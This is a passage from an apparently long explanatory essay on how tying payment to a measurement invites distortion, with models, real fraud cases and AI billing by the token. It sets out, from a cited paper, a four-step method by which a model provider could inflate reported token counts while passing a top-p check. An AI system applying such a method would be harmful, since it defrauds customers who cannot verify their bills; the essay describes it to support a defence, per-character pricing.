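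The engine can do better still by committing itself to 0.59. A small cut below 0.68 makes almost no difference to how well the engine uses the data it has, but it reduces gaming at once, so the data improve. If ignoring the statistic altogether produces an average squared error of 1, the paper's formula gives these results, provided the engine also corrects for the average amount of gaming:

| Weight on the statistic | Average squared error |
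|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.00 |
| 1 (expect no gaming) | 1.00 |
| 0.68 (adjust until nothing changes) | 0.32 |
| 0.59 (commit in advance) | 0.29 |

An engine that takes the statistic at face value does no better here than one that ignores it. Most of the improvement comes from expecting manipulation, and the commitment adds only a little. Frankel and Kartik show that it can add far more when the heaviest gamers tend to have the worst sites. The commitment is also hard to keep. Once the weight is 0.59 and gaming has fallen, the data would justify a weight of 0.74, so the engine has an incentive to switch. Competing banks may be unable to keep such a commitment at all, because a bank that deliberately gave credit scores too little weight would lose out to its rivals.

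A change in American disclosure rules made it possible to test whether knowing the measurer's stake helps. From 2006, companies had to publish more about executive pay, so investors could see better what managers gained from a good earnings report. The rule took effect at different times for different firms, so Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, could compare firms that had begun to disclose with firms that had not. Investors reacted more strongly to the earnings of the disclosing firms, mainly those that reported profits. A model by the accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia had predicted this in 2000. The stronger reaction shows that investors found the reports more credible, but not necessarily that they corrected them accurately.

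### A payment that depends on a mark

Now suppose the measurer receives a threshold payment *B* once the report reaches the mark *k*. There is no reason to report more than *k*, since a larger lie costs more and earns nothing extra. A measurer whose true value falls short therefore chooses between the truth and exactly *k*. Reporting *k* costs (*c*/2)(*k* − *t*)², which is worth paying as long as it is no more than *B*. Rearranging gives the range of shortfalls that a measurer will cover up:

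- *k* − *t* ≤ √(2*B*/*c*)

With the mark at 16 cubits, *B* equal to 1 and *c* equal to 2, the range is exactly one cubit. Every flood between 15 and 16 becomes a 16:

| True peak (cubits) | Cost of announcing 16 | Profit from the lie | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 | 1.44 | −0.44 | 14.8 |
| 15.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 16 (just worth it) |
| 15.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 16 |
| 15.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 16 |
| 16.4 | no lie needed | none | 16.4 |

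If 120 floods peaked evenly between 13 and 19 cubits, 20 within each cubit, the announcements would include 40 floods below 15 cubits, none between 15 and 16, 20 at exactly 16, and 60 spread above that. The cluster at 16 is bunching, and the gap below it is equally strong evidence of misreporting. Eighty floods would pass the 16-cubit mark instead of 60, so a quarter of the passes would be false. If a lie only brings the tax forward by a few weeks, as in Lane's accusation, *B* is smaller and the range of misreported floods is narrower.

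The range of shortfalls that the keeper covers up grows with the square root of the stake, so the government would need four times as much at stake before the keeper covered up shortfalls of two cubits. Even a payer who knows *B* and *c* cannot work out the true level by subtraction, because an announcement of 16 could mean any level from 15 to 16.

The government could raise the mark to 17. It would then be worth reporting floods between 16 and 17 as 17, but not lower ones, so the tax would fall due in exactly the years when the river truly reached 16. However, this depends on the keeper lying in 20 years when the flood was adequate. If the keeper refused to lie, the government would lose its tax in all 20.

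In company accounts, zero is the threshold between a loss and a profit. *Can Earnings Manipulation Create Value* cites a 1997 study by Burgstahler and Dichev, who concluded that 30–44% of firms with small losses before any manipulation adjusted their figures to show a profit. The paper also describes a model by Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser of a manager with a bonus-like contract. The manager's incentive to manipulate depends partly on how high earnings are beforehand, so the same bonus can tempt some managers and not others, as in the flood example.

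In a contest for first place, payment depends on passing a threshold that the other contestants set. The amount of exaggeration that serves a contestant best therefore depends on how much the others exaggerate. This may be true of AI developers competing for the top of a leaderboard. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) finds that when *N* candidates spend resources to look good in a winner-take-all contest, they use up (*N* − 1)/*N* of the surplus it offers, or half with two candidates and nine-tenths with ten.

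### Audits and fines

So far *c* has stood for every cost of lying at once. The economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 analysed crime as a choice between expected gains and expected punishments, provided a way to treat detection separately. Suppose an auditor checks a report with probability *a*, and on finding a lie cancels the payment and imposes a fine *F*. Before the cost of falsifying, a measurer below the mark can expect to gain:

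- expected gain = (1 − *a*) × *B* − *a* × *F*

This amount replaces *B* in the formula for the range. If the auditor checks one announcement in ten and the fine is four times the payment, the expected gain falls from 1 to 0.5. The keeper then raises readings of about 15.3 cubits and above, instead of all readings from 15 up. A fine of nine times the payment removes the gain. If the auditor checks one announcement in four, a fine of three times the payment is enough to remove it.

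In theory, rare audits with very large fines deter distortion as well as frequent audits with modest fines, and they cost less. In practice, a measurer may be unable to pay a very large fine, and auditors sometimes punish an honest measurer for a faulty instrument. The chance of detection also depends on how the measurement is distorted. Shading is harder to prove than misreporting, so heavier penalties for misreporting may lead some measurers to shade instead.

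Deterrence is also harder to sustain if the payer decides each time whether to audit. Suppose an audit costs 5 coins and recovers 100 from each false claim. Audits then pay for themselves only if at least one claim in twenty is false. If they deterred all false claims, a payer who considered only the immediate return would stop auditing, and false claims would resume. To deter them permanently, the payer has to keep auditing even when the audits find nothing.

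### Distortion without a lie

Tying pay to a measurement can also do harm when the measurement is reported accurately. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, speaking and writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed salary, which the opponents preferred, can be best even when the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

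They prove this for a builder who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his care and courtesy. At a fixed price, the builder is content to do a certain amount of work and will divide his attention however the homeowner asks. A bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he moves all his attention to speed. If a job done without any care is worthless, the homeowner does best by offering no bonus.

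The result is so stark because the model treats hours as perfectly interchangeable. In their more general version the best bonus depends on how strongly the two tasks compete. Leaving out chance errors in the measurement, it is:

- best bonus = value of the measured work − (value of the unmeasured work × displacement)

Displacement is the amount of unmeasured work that the person drops for each extra unit of measured work. If a unit of either kind is worth 10 and each extra unit of test preparation displaces 0.6 units of other teaching, the bonus per unit should be 4, not 10. If it displaces more than one unit, the bonus should be negative. Displacement can itself be negative, because learning to read may make it easier to teach a child to think. If each extra unit of basic teaching added half a unit of other teaching, the bonus should be 15.

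Holmstrom and Milgrom find support in the contracts that businesses write. Contracts often give commercial builders a financial incentive to finish on time but seldom give home renovators one, even though delays can be very disruptive for the household. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, so a bonus for speed is less likely to reduce quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that another explanation could be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make any deadline meaningless. In the electronics industry, researchers found that the difficulty of measuring one person's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff instead of independent agents, who typically work on commission.

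In a related model by George Baker (1992), an employee may know that an hour's work would add a lot to the measured result but little to the employer's profit on some days, and the reverse on others. An employee paid by the measure therefore works hard on the wrong days. Employers who foresee this offer weaker incentives, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the builder.

None of these people has misreported anything. The builder did finish on time, and an auditor would find his completion date correct. But a strong incentive can cause both problems at once. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

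### Why a good contract may tolerate some lying

A payer could end exaggeration by refusing to let anything depend on the report. This is usually a bad bargain, because the same payment that encourages lying may also encourage work. Suppose a manager can raise true output *t* at a personal cost of *t*²/2, and can also exaggerate it at the cost used above, with *c* equal to 2. Each unit of true output is worth 1 to the owner. If the owner pays *p* per reported unit, the manager produces *p* units and exaggerates by *p*/2:

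| Pay per reported unit | True output | Exaggeration | Value left after the costs of work and lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

If the owner doesn't pay for results, the manager reports honestly but produces nothing. Under the best contract, the owner pays two-thirds of what output is worth and accepts that the manager will overstate output by half. If the owner could rule out lying, they would pay the full value of output and the arrangement would produce a value of 0.5. The possibility of exaggeration reduces that value by a third.

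Crocker and Slemrod (2006), in *The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation*, reach the same conclusion in a model where only the manager sees the firm's actual earnings and can spend resources to inflate the report. No contract based on reported earnings can lead the manager both to maximise profit and to report it honestly, so an efficient contract must allow some manipulation.

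The idea is older than the work on managers' pay. *Optimal Contracts Under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989) considers a person who wants to share the risk of an uncertain income and can falsify that income at a cost. For many kinds of falsification cost, the best contract that gives no reason to lie sets a payment that is flat at low incomes and then rises with income, but by less than one for one. The gentle slope limits the gain from lying. If a farmer has to hand over 40% of each reported sack of grain and hiding a sack costs him half its value, he has no reason to hide any, but at 60% he does. Lacker and Weinberg add that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though never at the highest incomes.

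Insurance has the same problem, except that the customer reports a loss. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) distinguishes models in which the insurer pays to verify a claim from models in which the customer pays to build up a false one. In *Insurance Fraud and Optimal Claims Settlement Strategies* (Crocker and Tennyson, 1999), the insurer sees only the size of the claim. *Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (Crocker and Morgan, 1998) looks to the design of the insurance contract to curb fraud. An insurer that pays 80% of each pound claimed gives the customer a stake of 0.8 per pound, so under the basic formula claims rise by 0.8/*c*. Exaggeration is greatest under full cover, and the insurer can eliminate it only by offering no cover.

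Manipulation may even add information. *Lying to Speak the Truth* (Povel and Strobl, 2019) describes a manager who works hard but has bad luck, so an imperfect performance measure wrongly shows a poor result. If the manager then pushes the figure up, it becomes a better guide to how hard the manager worked. This helps only if hard-working managers are more inclined to manipulate than lazy ones, and the firm has to create that difference by also tying pay to the company's eventual value. In all these models the contract suits the people who sign it, but the exaggerated number can mislead a lender or customer who later takes it at face value.

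### Which way the number moves

The basic model also applies when the measurer wants a low figure. If each reported unit costs the measurer money, *p* is negative and the same formula puts the best report below the true value. In general, people distort a measurement in the direction that benefits them, but only if they have access to it. A farmer in Upper Egypt had good reason to want a low reading at Cairo, but he had no access to the column.

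Whether someone gains from distorting a measurement depends on everything the number affects, which may include more than the payment officially tied to it. The Pakistani electricity companies, for example, could gain from billing extra units even when customers did not pay. The same person can also gain from a low number on one reading and a high number on the next, as was the case for the teaching staff rumoured to have lowered the first test score. The direction of the incentive therefore has to be worked out separately for each reading.

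Two parties with opposite interests can sometimes influence the same result. Suppose a seller gains one coin for each unit on the scale and a buyer loses one. The seller, with a *c* of 2, pushes the reading up by half a unit. The buyer, who finds interference harder and has a *c* of 4, pushes it down by a quarter. The reading ends up a quarter of a unit too high, which favours the seller. If both found cheating equally easy, their distortions would cancel out and the reading would be correct, but both would still have spent money on distorting it.

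Rivals help a decision-maker more when they expose each other's omissions than when they all misreport. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, the parties to a decision try to sway it by choosing which true facts to disclose. Each has a reason to reveal what the other left out, so competition limits how far either can mislead the decision-maker. If disclosure takes time or money, however, the parties typically leave some facts unreported, and the decision-maker may get a better result by barring one of them from reporting.

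People in opposed roles can also share interests. In Campbell's example, police officers and burglars both gained when a burglar confessed to crimes he had not committed. A check by a second party works only if that party loses from the error, can discover it, and cannot be bought off with a share of the gain.

### When payment leaves the number alone

Tying payment to a measurement doesn't distort it when a lie would not change the payment. In the example with 120 floods, the keeper told the truth about 100 of them because the river had either passed the mark or fallen too far short for a lie to help. Payment can also be safe when the cheapest way to change the reading is to change the thing it measures. If a household can insulate its hot-water tank for less than it would cost to tamper with a sealed meter, a high electricity price leads it to use less electricity.

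Expected punishment can have the same effect under a proportional payment. If an auditor finds one false unit in five and the fine for each one found is at least five times the price of a unit, even the first false unit loses money, so the measurer reports the truth.

The basic formula may also overestimate lying when the stakes are small. It assigns almost no penalty to a tiny lie, so any payment produces some exaggeration. But many people seem to be bothered by any lie, however small. Kartik notes that participants in experiments often reveal more than theories of costless lying predict. Suppose the keeper with a *c* of 2 suffers an additional loss, worth one coin, whenever he announces a false figure. Before that loss, the most he can gain by lying is *p*²/(2*c*), or *p*²/4, so he stays honest as long as the reward is below two coins per cubit. Just above two coins, he starts to exaggerate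 by about a whole cubit. A government that tested the scheme at one coin per cubit would have found no lying, and might have wrongly concluded that the keeper would stay honest at higher rewards.

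## How often are paid-for measurements distorted, and by how much?

People who distort a measurement usually hide it, so there are two kinds of evidence about them. Court cases and police inquiries show in detail how particular people did it. Statistical studies estimate how much distortion there was across a whole city or country, usually without identifying anyone responsible.

### Rain gauges in Colorado

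The US government subsidises rainfall insurance for pasture and animal fodder. The Colorado Sun explains how it works in an investigation of a fraud near the Kansas border. Officials divide the land into squares of 17 by 17 miles, each with at least four reliable weather stations. The farmer picks two important months and a level, such as 80% of the usual rainfall. The policy pays if less rain than that falls in those months, even if the grass grew well. Cover of $2,000 costs about $200, and the government pays half of that cost.

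In one case, a payment depended on a reading falling below a threshold. Between July 2016 and June 2017, farmers Patrick Esch and Ed Dean Jagers conspired with others to produce low readings by blocking and damaging gauges, according to *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado.

The conspirators tampered with gauges in which a funnel leads rain into a small bucket on a seesaw. After every hundredth of an inch of rain, the bucket tips and closes an electrical circuit, which sends a signal to the weather service. The conspirators made the record show less rain than had fallen by covering gauges with a cake pan or discs from farm machinery, filling funnels with silicone, punching a hole in a collector, loosening the bolts of a bucket and cutting signal wires.

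Forecasters noticed storm clouds passing over stations that recorded no rain, and by the end of April 2017 technicians had filed more than a dozen unusual repair reports. Jennifer Stark, who ran the regional weather office, at first suspected faulty equipment. Department of Agriculture investigators, who had noticed warning signs in the insurance claims, then contacted her office. After the two offices compared what they had seen, it became clear that the gauges had been tampered with. Stark has seen no other case of gauge tampering in 31 years with the weather service.

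By the end of June the conspirators had collected about $3 million. Esch and Jagers later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution, plus $3.5 million to settle civil claims. In 2024, seven years after the tampering, Esch spent two months in custody and Jagers spent six. The audit formula in the previous section can be used to estimate the deterrent roughly, if the restitution counts as returning the money and the civil settlement counts as the fine. Leaving aside prison and legal costs, the fraud would still have been profitable on average for anyone who thought the chance of being caught was below about 47%.

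The convictions cover one year, but the tampering may have happened in other years too. Mark Fox, a farmhand who helped to cover the gauges, told investigators that the scheme went back at least to 2010. Fox is a poor witness, because he had repeatedly demanded money from Esch for his silence and stood to receive a share of whatever the government recovered. Prosecutors looked into other years but ran into the time limits for bringing charges. They also had to avoid accusing innocent neighbours, since anyone insured in the same square could have received a payment for the false drought without knowing about the tampering.

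### A temperature sensor in Paris

On the website Polymarket, people bet on events such as the highest temperature in a city on a given day. Polymarket settled its Paris temperature bets using a single sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, run by the national weather service, Météo-France. On the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026 the sensor recorded sudden jumps of 4 °C and 5 °C, and each jump produced the highest reading of its day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). On 15 April the reading had reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and then fallen to 16.9 °C. It then rose to 21.9 °C in twelve minutes, while the humidity dropped abruptly.

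One user won $14,000 on the first day by betting on 22 °C, as Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. On the second day, another user bet $119 that the temperature would go above 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). That profit was about 180 times the stake, which implies that other bettors had put the chance at roughly 0.5%. The stake was twenty times the user's typical bet, and the account later disappeared from the site.

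Weather enthusiasts, other bettors and a meteorologist whose firm certifies weather insurance spotted the jumps. Bubblemaps, an analytics firm, found that no other station in the area had recorded the 15 April jump. Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police that someone had tampered with its data system. It told DL News that the complaint was based on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data.

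Together these facts make tampering likely, but they do not show who did it or how. A popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hair dryer began as a guess on internet forums. The winning bets are consistent with a plan to heat the sensor, but winning a large sum does not prove that the bettor went near it.

The official inquiry has not publicly settled the matter. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from the French gambling regulator, ANJ. In mid-July the regulator wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". It had just ordered internet providers to block Polymarket on the ground that the site promoted illegal gambling, so the order is not a finding about the sensor. Polymarket (2026) filed a challenge to the block in August. News reports do not appear to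 mention any arrest or charge over the readings.

Polymarket now settles its Paris bets with a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. It neither cancelled the April contracts nor refunded the losers, as Mealha notes in *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?*. People other than the losing bettors may also have been at risk, because pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for take-offs and landings. The amount bet on such readings is also growing. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that weather bets on Kalshi, a rival site, were on course to reach $1.1 billion a year by August 2026.

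### Why cases do not give a rate

In both cases, someone physically interfered with an official instrument for money, or very probably did. Neither weather service gained anything from the false readings, so people other than the measurer can tamper with a reading. The cases don't show how common tampering is.

The number of known cases depends on how much tampering occurs and how much of it people notice. Ten known cases would mean twenty in total if half of all tampering is noticed, or a thousand if only one case in a hundred is. Known cases are also likely to be the crude ones. A temperature jump of five degrees in twelve minutes attracted attention within hours, but an extra half degree on a warm afternoon might have won a bet unnoticed.

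Routine checks can miss the same cases. The agency that oversees US crop insurance told The Colorado Sun that its review of a sample of 2022 policies found no fraud. But if the reviewers compared payments with the official rainfall figures, they would have missed a false claim based on a blocked gauge.

To estimate how often measurements are distorted, researchers need a second measurement for every reading in some population, including those that nobody suspects. Honest measurements also disagree, so researchers check whether the difference between the two grows where, or when, more money depends on the reading.

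### Imports that disappeared on the way to China

A shipment from Hong Kong to mainland China appears in two sets of records. Hong Kong records an export, and Chinese customs records an import and taxes it according to its value and type. An importer therefore has a reason to distort the second record, while the first has no effect on the Chinese tax. Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the two records for 1,663 kinds of product in 1998. For each product they calculated:

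- gap = log(exports that Hong Kong recorded) − log(imports that China recorded)

They then compared the gap with the tax rate (tariff plus value-added tax) and found that the gap grew by about 3% for each extra percentage point of tax. Suppose Hong Kong records exports of $100 for each of two products, one taxed at 30% and the other at 40%. If China records $90 for the first, it would record only about $67 for the second.

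The result measures how evasion responds to tax, not the total amount of evasion. On average, China recorded more imports from Hong Kong than Hong Kong recorded as its own exports, so the gap was negative. Fisman and Wei attribute this to goods from elsewhere, such as Taiwan, that passed through Hong Kong and were sometimes counted by Chinese customs as Hong Kong products. These mistakes add a lot of noise, but they should not create a link between the gap and the tax rate, because a product was taxed at the same rate wherever it came from.

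The records also indicate that importers brought the goods through customs but declared too low a value or named a similar product with a lower tax. If they had smuggled part of a shipment past customs, the quantities in the Chinese records should have fallen short as tax rates rose, but Fisman and Wei found no such pattern for total quantities. For a given tax on a product, the gap was larger when similar products were taxed less.

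Furniture provides a simple test of this. In 1996 China's highest and lowest tax rates within a narrow class of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the reporting gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates. In 1997 China introduced a uniform rate for furniture, which removed the reason to mislabel it, and that difference shrank to about 3%.

The gap hardly responded to tax at low rates and began to grow markedly only above about 34%, the median rate. This pattern would be expected if evasion had a fixed drawback, such as a minimum punishment, that outweighed a small tax saving. A higher official rate also did not increase the gap for products whose importers were fully exempt from tariffs. This weakens the argument that highly taxed goods are simply hard to count, because exempt goods with high official rates should then have shown large gaps too.

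The distortion was expensive for the Chinese treasury. At the average tax rate of 36%, adding one percentage point raises the tax on each declared dollar by 2.8% but reduces the declared value by about 3%. Revenue would therefore fall slightly even if the same goods kept arriving. *Tax Evasion and Missing Imports* (Mengistu, Molla and Mascagni, 2019) also finds more evasion when tax rates increase, although the relationship does not hold in every case.

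### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Most school tests have no second set of records to check against, so Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for signs of cheating in the test results themselves. They studied the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test in reading and mathematics, in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. Their data contained every pupil's answers, from about 1,000 classrooms per grade each year. School staff could cheat after the test because they were supposed to erase stray pencil marks and darken faint ones before sending the answer sheets for scanning.

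Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs. One is a large rise in a class's scores that does not last. A pupil who has learned more should still know it a year later, but a pupil whose teacher corrected the answer sheet will fall back. They ranked each class from 0 to 1 by its gain this year and again by the same pupils' gain the following year, and calculated:

- score fluctuation = (this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

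A class with an excellent teacher might rank 0.95 this year and 0.50 the next, which gives a score of 1.15. A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.05 gets a score of 1.81.

The other sign is an odd pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to change the answers to the same run of questions on many sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt combined a measure of such blocks with three related measures, such as whether pupils in a class got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

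Strange answers and erratic scores can each appear by chance. In most classes the two were almost unrelated, but among the classes with the very strangest answers, erratic scores suddenly became much more common. Jacob and Levitt took the excess over the ordinary pattern as their estimate of cheating. Suppose the ordinary pattern predicts that 60 of 1,000 classes with highly suspicious answers will have erratic scores, and 160 actually do. The estimate would be 100 cheating classes, although nobody could tell which of the 160 had cheated.

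By this method, cheating occurred on at least one of the four parts of the test in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms each year, depending on where Jacob and Levitt drew the line for "suspicious". To find out how much they were missing, they altered real answer sheets themselves and ran the method on the results:

| Wrong answers corrected per pupil | Pupils affected | Detected if the answers form one block | Detected if the answers are scattered |
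|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | Half the class | Under 60% | 34% |
| 6 | The whole class | Very likely | Almost always |

The estimate is therefore a minimum. It also leaves out subtler methods, such as giving pupils extra time, and the common pattern of whole classes ending the test with a long string of the same letter, apparently because teachers had filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so filling in blanks could only help.

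Two checks suggest that the method detects cheating. When Jacob and Levitt randomly assigned pupils to imaginary classrooms, the method found no cheating in them. The school system also let them retest some classes in a way that prevented teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes the method had flagged, while the other classes kept their gains.

A change of leadership in 1996 provides evidence that cheating was linked to incentives. The tests mattered much more afterwards, particularly for low-achieving pupils, and cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms. Cheating was less common where it was harder, as in mixed-grade classes that took two different tests at once, and where there was less to gain, as in classes with many pupils whose scores did not count officially. These patterns make it difficult to attribute the results to a few dishonest people who would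 have cheated anyway.

The statistics do not show who altered the answers, and Jacob and Levitt count cheating by administrators as "teacher cheating". *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of cheating scandals in American schools, finds that large outbreaks tend to begin with school and district leaders organising cheating among their staff. An estimate for individual classrooms in one city may therefore be a poor guide to a district where leaders pressure staff to cheat.

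Other investigators have looked for cheating in the erasures on answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt describe a prize-winning Connecticut school where the testing company counted up to five times as many erasures in 1996 as in the district's other schools. Of the school's erasures, 89% changed a wrong answer to a right one, and scores fell when the pupils retook the test. Counting erasures detects cheating only when someone corrects pupils' sheets, so it would miss a teacher who had taught the answers in advance.

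### Vaccinations at twenty dollars each

In 2000 Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having had three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments therefore supplied the counts that determined their own payments.

*Tracking Progress Towards Universal Childhood Immunisation* (Lim and colleagues, 2008) checked the counts against household surveys, in which interviewers look at children's vaccination cards or ask their mothers. By 2006 the 51 countries in the scheme had reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children. The surveys implied 7.4 million, with an uncertainty range of 5.7 to 9.2 million. Gavi had paid about $290 million. At $20 a child, payments based on the surveys would have been about $150 million.

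Some of this difference may be honest error, since clinics can count the same child twice and mothers can forget a dose. But the payments were associated with a wider difference between the official and survey figures, and ordinary errors would explain this only if they happened to increase at the same time.

*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compares official statistics with household surveys in African countries and finds the same problem. It also finds the problem in primary schools, where official enrolment diverged from the survey figures after governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil. In the vaccination scheme, governments misled a foreign donor. Here the schools misled their own government, so a ministry may pass on a false total in good faith.

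The estimates from China, Chicago and the vaccination scheme cannot be combined into one typical rate because they measure different things. The first is how much misreporting changes with each percentage point of tax, the second is the share of classrooms with misreporting, and the third is how much a reported total was inflated. A small share of dishonest measurers can also produce a large error in the total if they exaggerate a great deal.

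### Payment that did not distort the result

*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in rural government schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Randomly chosen schools offered teachers a bonus based on how much their pupils' scores improved in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in ordinary schools. The mathematics gain would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

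Pupils also took tests in science and social studies, for which teachers received no bonus. If teachers had only drilled pupils for the tests that earned bonuses, or neglected everything else, scores in these subjects should have stayed the same or fallen. These scores also rose, so most of the improvement was probably real. But outsiders gave and marked the tests, so the experiment can't show what teachers would have done if they had handled the answer sheets themselves.

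Chicago provides some evidence on that point, because schools there did handle the answer sheets. Jacob and Levitt found no increase in cheating after 1996 in classes with average or high-achieving pupils. Their staff had much the same opportunity to cheat as their colleagues, but the new policies put less pressure on them.

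## Which AI measurements already decide money or permission?

Some AI measurements determine payments through a written rule, as a tariff turns a meter reading into a bill. Others only influence people who are free to ignore them, such as a customer who chooses a model partly for its leaderboard rank. A written rule makes distortion easier to look for, because it shows which number is worth changing and by how much. The table includes lapsed and proposed rules.

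| Measurement | Measurer | What depends on it | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens (pieces of text) in a model's answers | The company that runs the model | The customer's bill | Written rule |
| Number of enquiries an AI agent resolves | Usually the agent's seller | The customer's bill | Written rule |
| Objectivity of a model's answers | Not specified | US defence contracts | Written criterion |
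| Use and impact of military AI systems | US defence department | Funding of its AI projects | Written rule |
| Whether OpenAI has reached "AGI" | OpenAI, later with an expert panel | Microsoft's revenue share and rights | Written rule, apparently ended in April 2026 |
| Score on hidden test tasks | Organiser of the contest | Prize money | Written rule |
| Place on a leaderboard | Operator of the leaderboard | Bets, sales and investment | Written rule for bets, influence for the rest |
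| Risks of a general-purpose model | Developer and European Commission | Access to the EU market | Law, with discretion |
| Risks of an advanced model | Government staff or independent bodies | Permission to release it in the US | Proposed laws |

### Billing by the token

A language model writes its answers one token at a time, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a symbol. Companies that run models for other people usually charge a fixed price per token. The company sees the whole process, while the customer sees only the finished text and the company's count.

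The customer can't work out the token count from the text, because the same text can break into tokens in several ways. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus". If the model produced "Dam" and then "ascus", the customer owes for two tokens. A dishonest company could report the same word as "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four.

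This is misreporting under a proportional payment. The company pays to generate only the real tokens, so each invented one is almost pure profit. Competition can make this worse. Suppose a dishonest company charges 20% less per token than an honest rival and reports 25% more tokens. It earns as much per answer as the rival, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, but its list price looks cheaper, so it takes the rival's customers.

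Customers would have some protection if the company had to reveal the probabilities behind each token. Under a common method called top-p sampling, a model draws its next token from the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, say 0.95. A token outside that group cannot have come from the model, so a customer who found one could dispute the bill. Splitting tokens at random soon produces tokens outside the group. Artola Velasco and colleagues also prove that finding the longest split that would pass the check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

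But a dishonest company doesn't need the longest split, only one longer than the truth. The paper describes a simple way to find one:

1. Take the token with the highest number in the model's vocabulary list, which is generally a long one.
2. Split it into two tokens that spell the same text, choosing the pair whose lower number is as high as possible.
3. Repeat this for a set number of splits.
4. Run the result through the model to see whether every token passes the check. If so, report the longer version. Otherwise report the true one.

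Artola Velasco and colleagues tried this on answers to 600 prompts from a public site where users compare models. With a small model from Meta's Llama family, the company could overcharge by up to 11.2% when *p* was 0.99, by 1.8% at 0.95 and by 0.28% at 0.90. The gain falls sharply when the model is allowed fewer unlikely tokens. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely choices more common when raised. These results used 1.3, and the method worked at values above 1, which are typical of creative writing.

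The last step takes computing power, so cheating pays only if:

- chance of passing × number of splits × price per token > cost of the check

If ten splits pass the check 30% of the time, the company gains the price of three tokens per answer on average, so splitting is profitable only if the check costs less than that. For the same Llama model with *p* at 0.99, the company still gained more than 10.5% after paying for the check, whatever its profit margin.

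As a remedy, the paper proposes charging by the character. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, the company would gain by reporting the more expensive one. To remove that incentive, every split must have the same price. One possible split is into single characters, so the price of any text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters, at least when the bill adds up a separate price for each token. If all characters cost the same, charging per character is the only scheme left.

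A company could change over without losing revenue on average by setting:

- price per character = price per token × average number of tokens per character

If tokens average four characters, the price per character should be a quarter of the old price per token. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it costs as much as two tokens used to, no matter how many tokens the company says the model used to produce it. The customer can check the character count with a word processor.

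The company's costs would still depend on tokens, so its profit would vary from answer to answer. In the experiments, a company with a 20% margin under token pricing would have made a profit on 92.4% of the Llama model's answers after the change. The losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as replies to prompts in languages other than English. The proof allows different prices for different characters, so a company could charge more for some scripts, but its price list would be harder to read.

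A company that charges per character can still inflate a bill in other ways. It can make its model wordier. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and a customer who pays for this text without seeing it can't count its characters either. A company could also run a cheaper model than the one it charges for. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite audits that other researchers have developed for both hidden tokens and substituted models.

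They do not accuse any company of inflating its token counts. They argue that the market increasingly includes small providers, which have less to lose than a large company that would be risking its reputation for a few per cent. They add that sellers in other industries have cheated despite contracts and regulators, as carmakers did with emissions data. A British household can have a suspect electricity meter tested by an independent examiner, but customers who buy tokens have no obvious equivalent. The EU's AI Act, for example, deals mainly with safety and fundamental rights, not the accuracy of bills.

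### Billing by the resolved case

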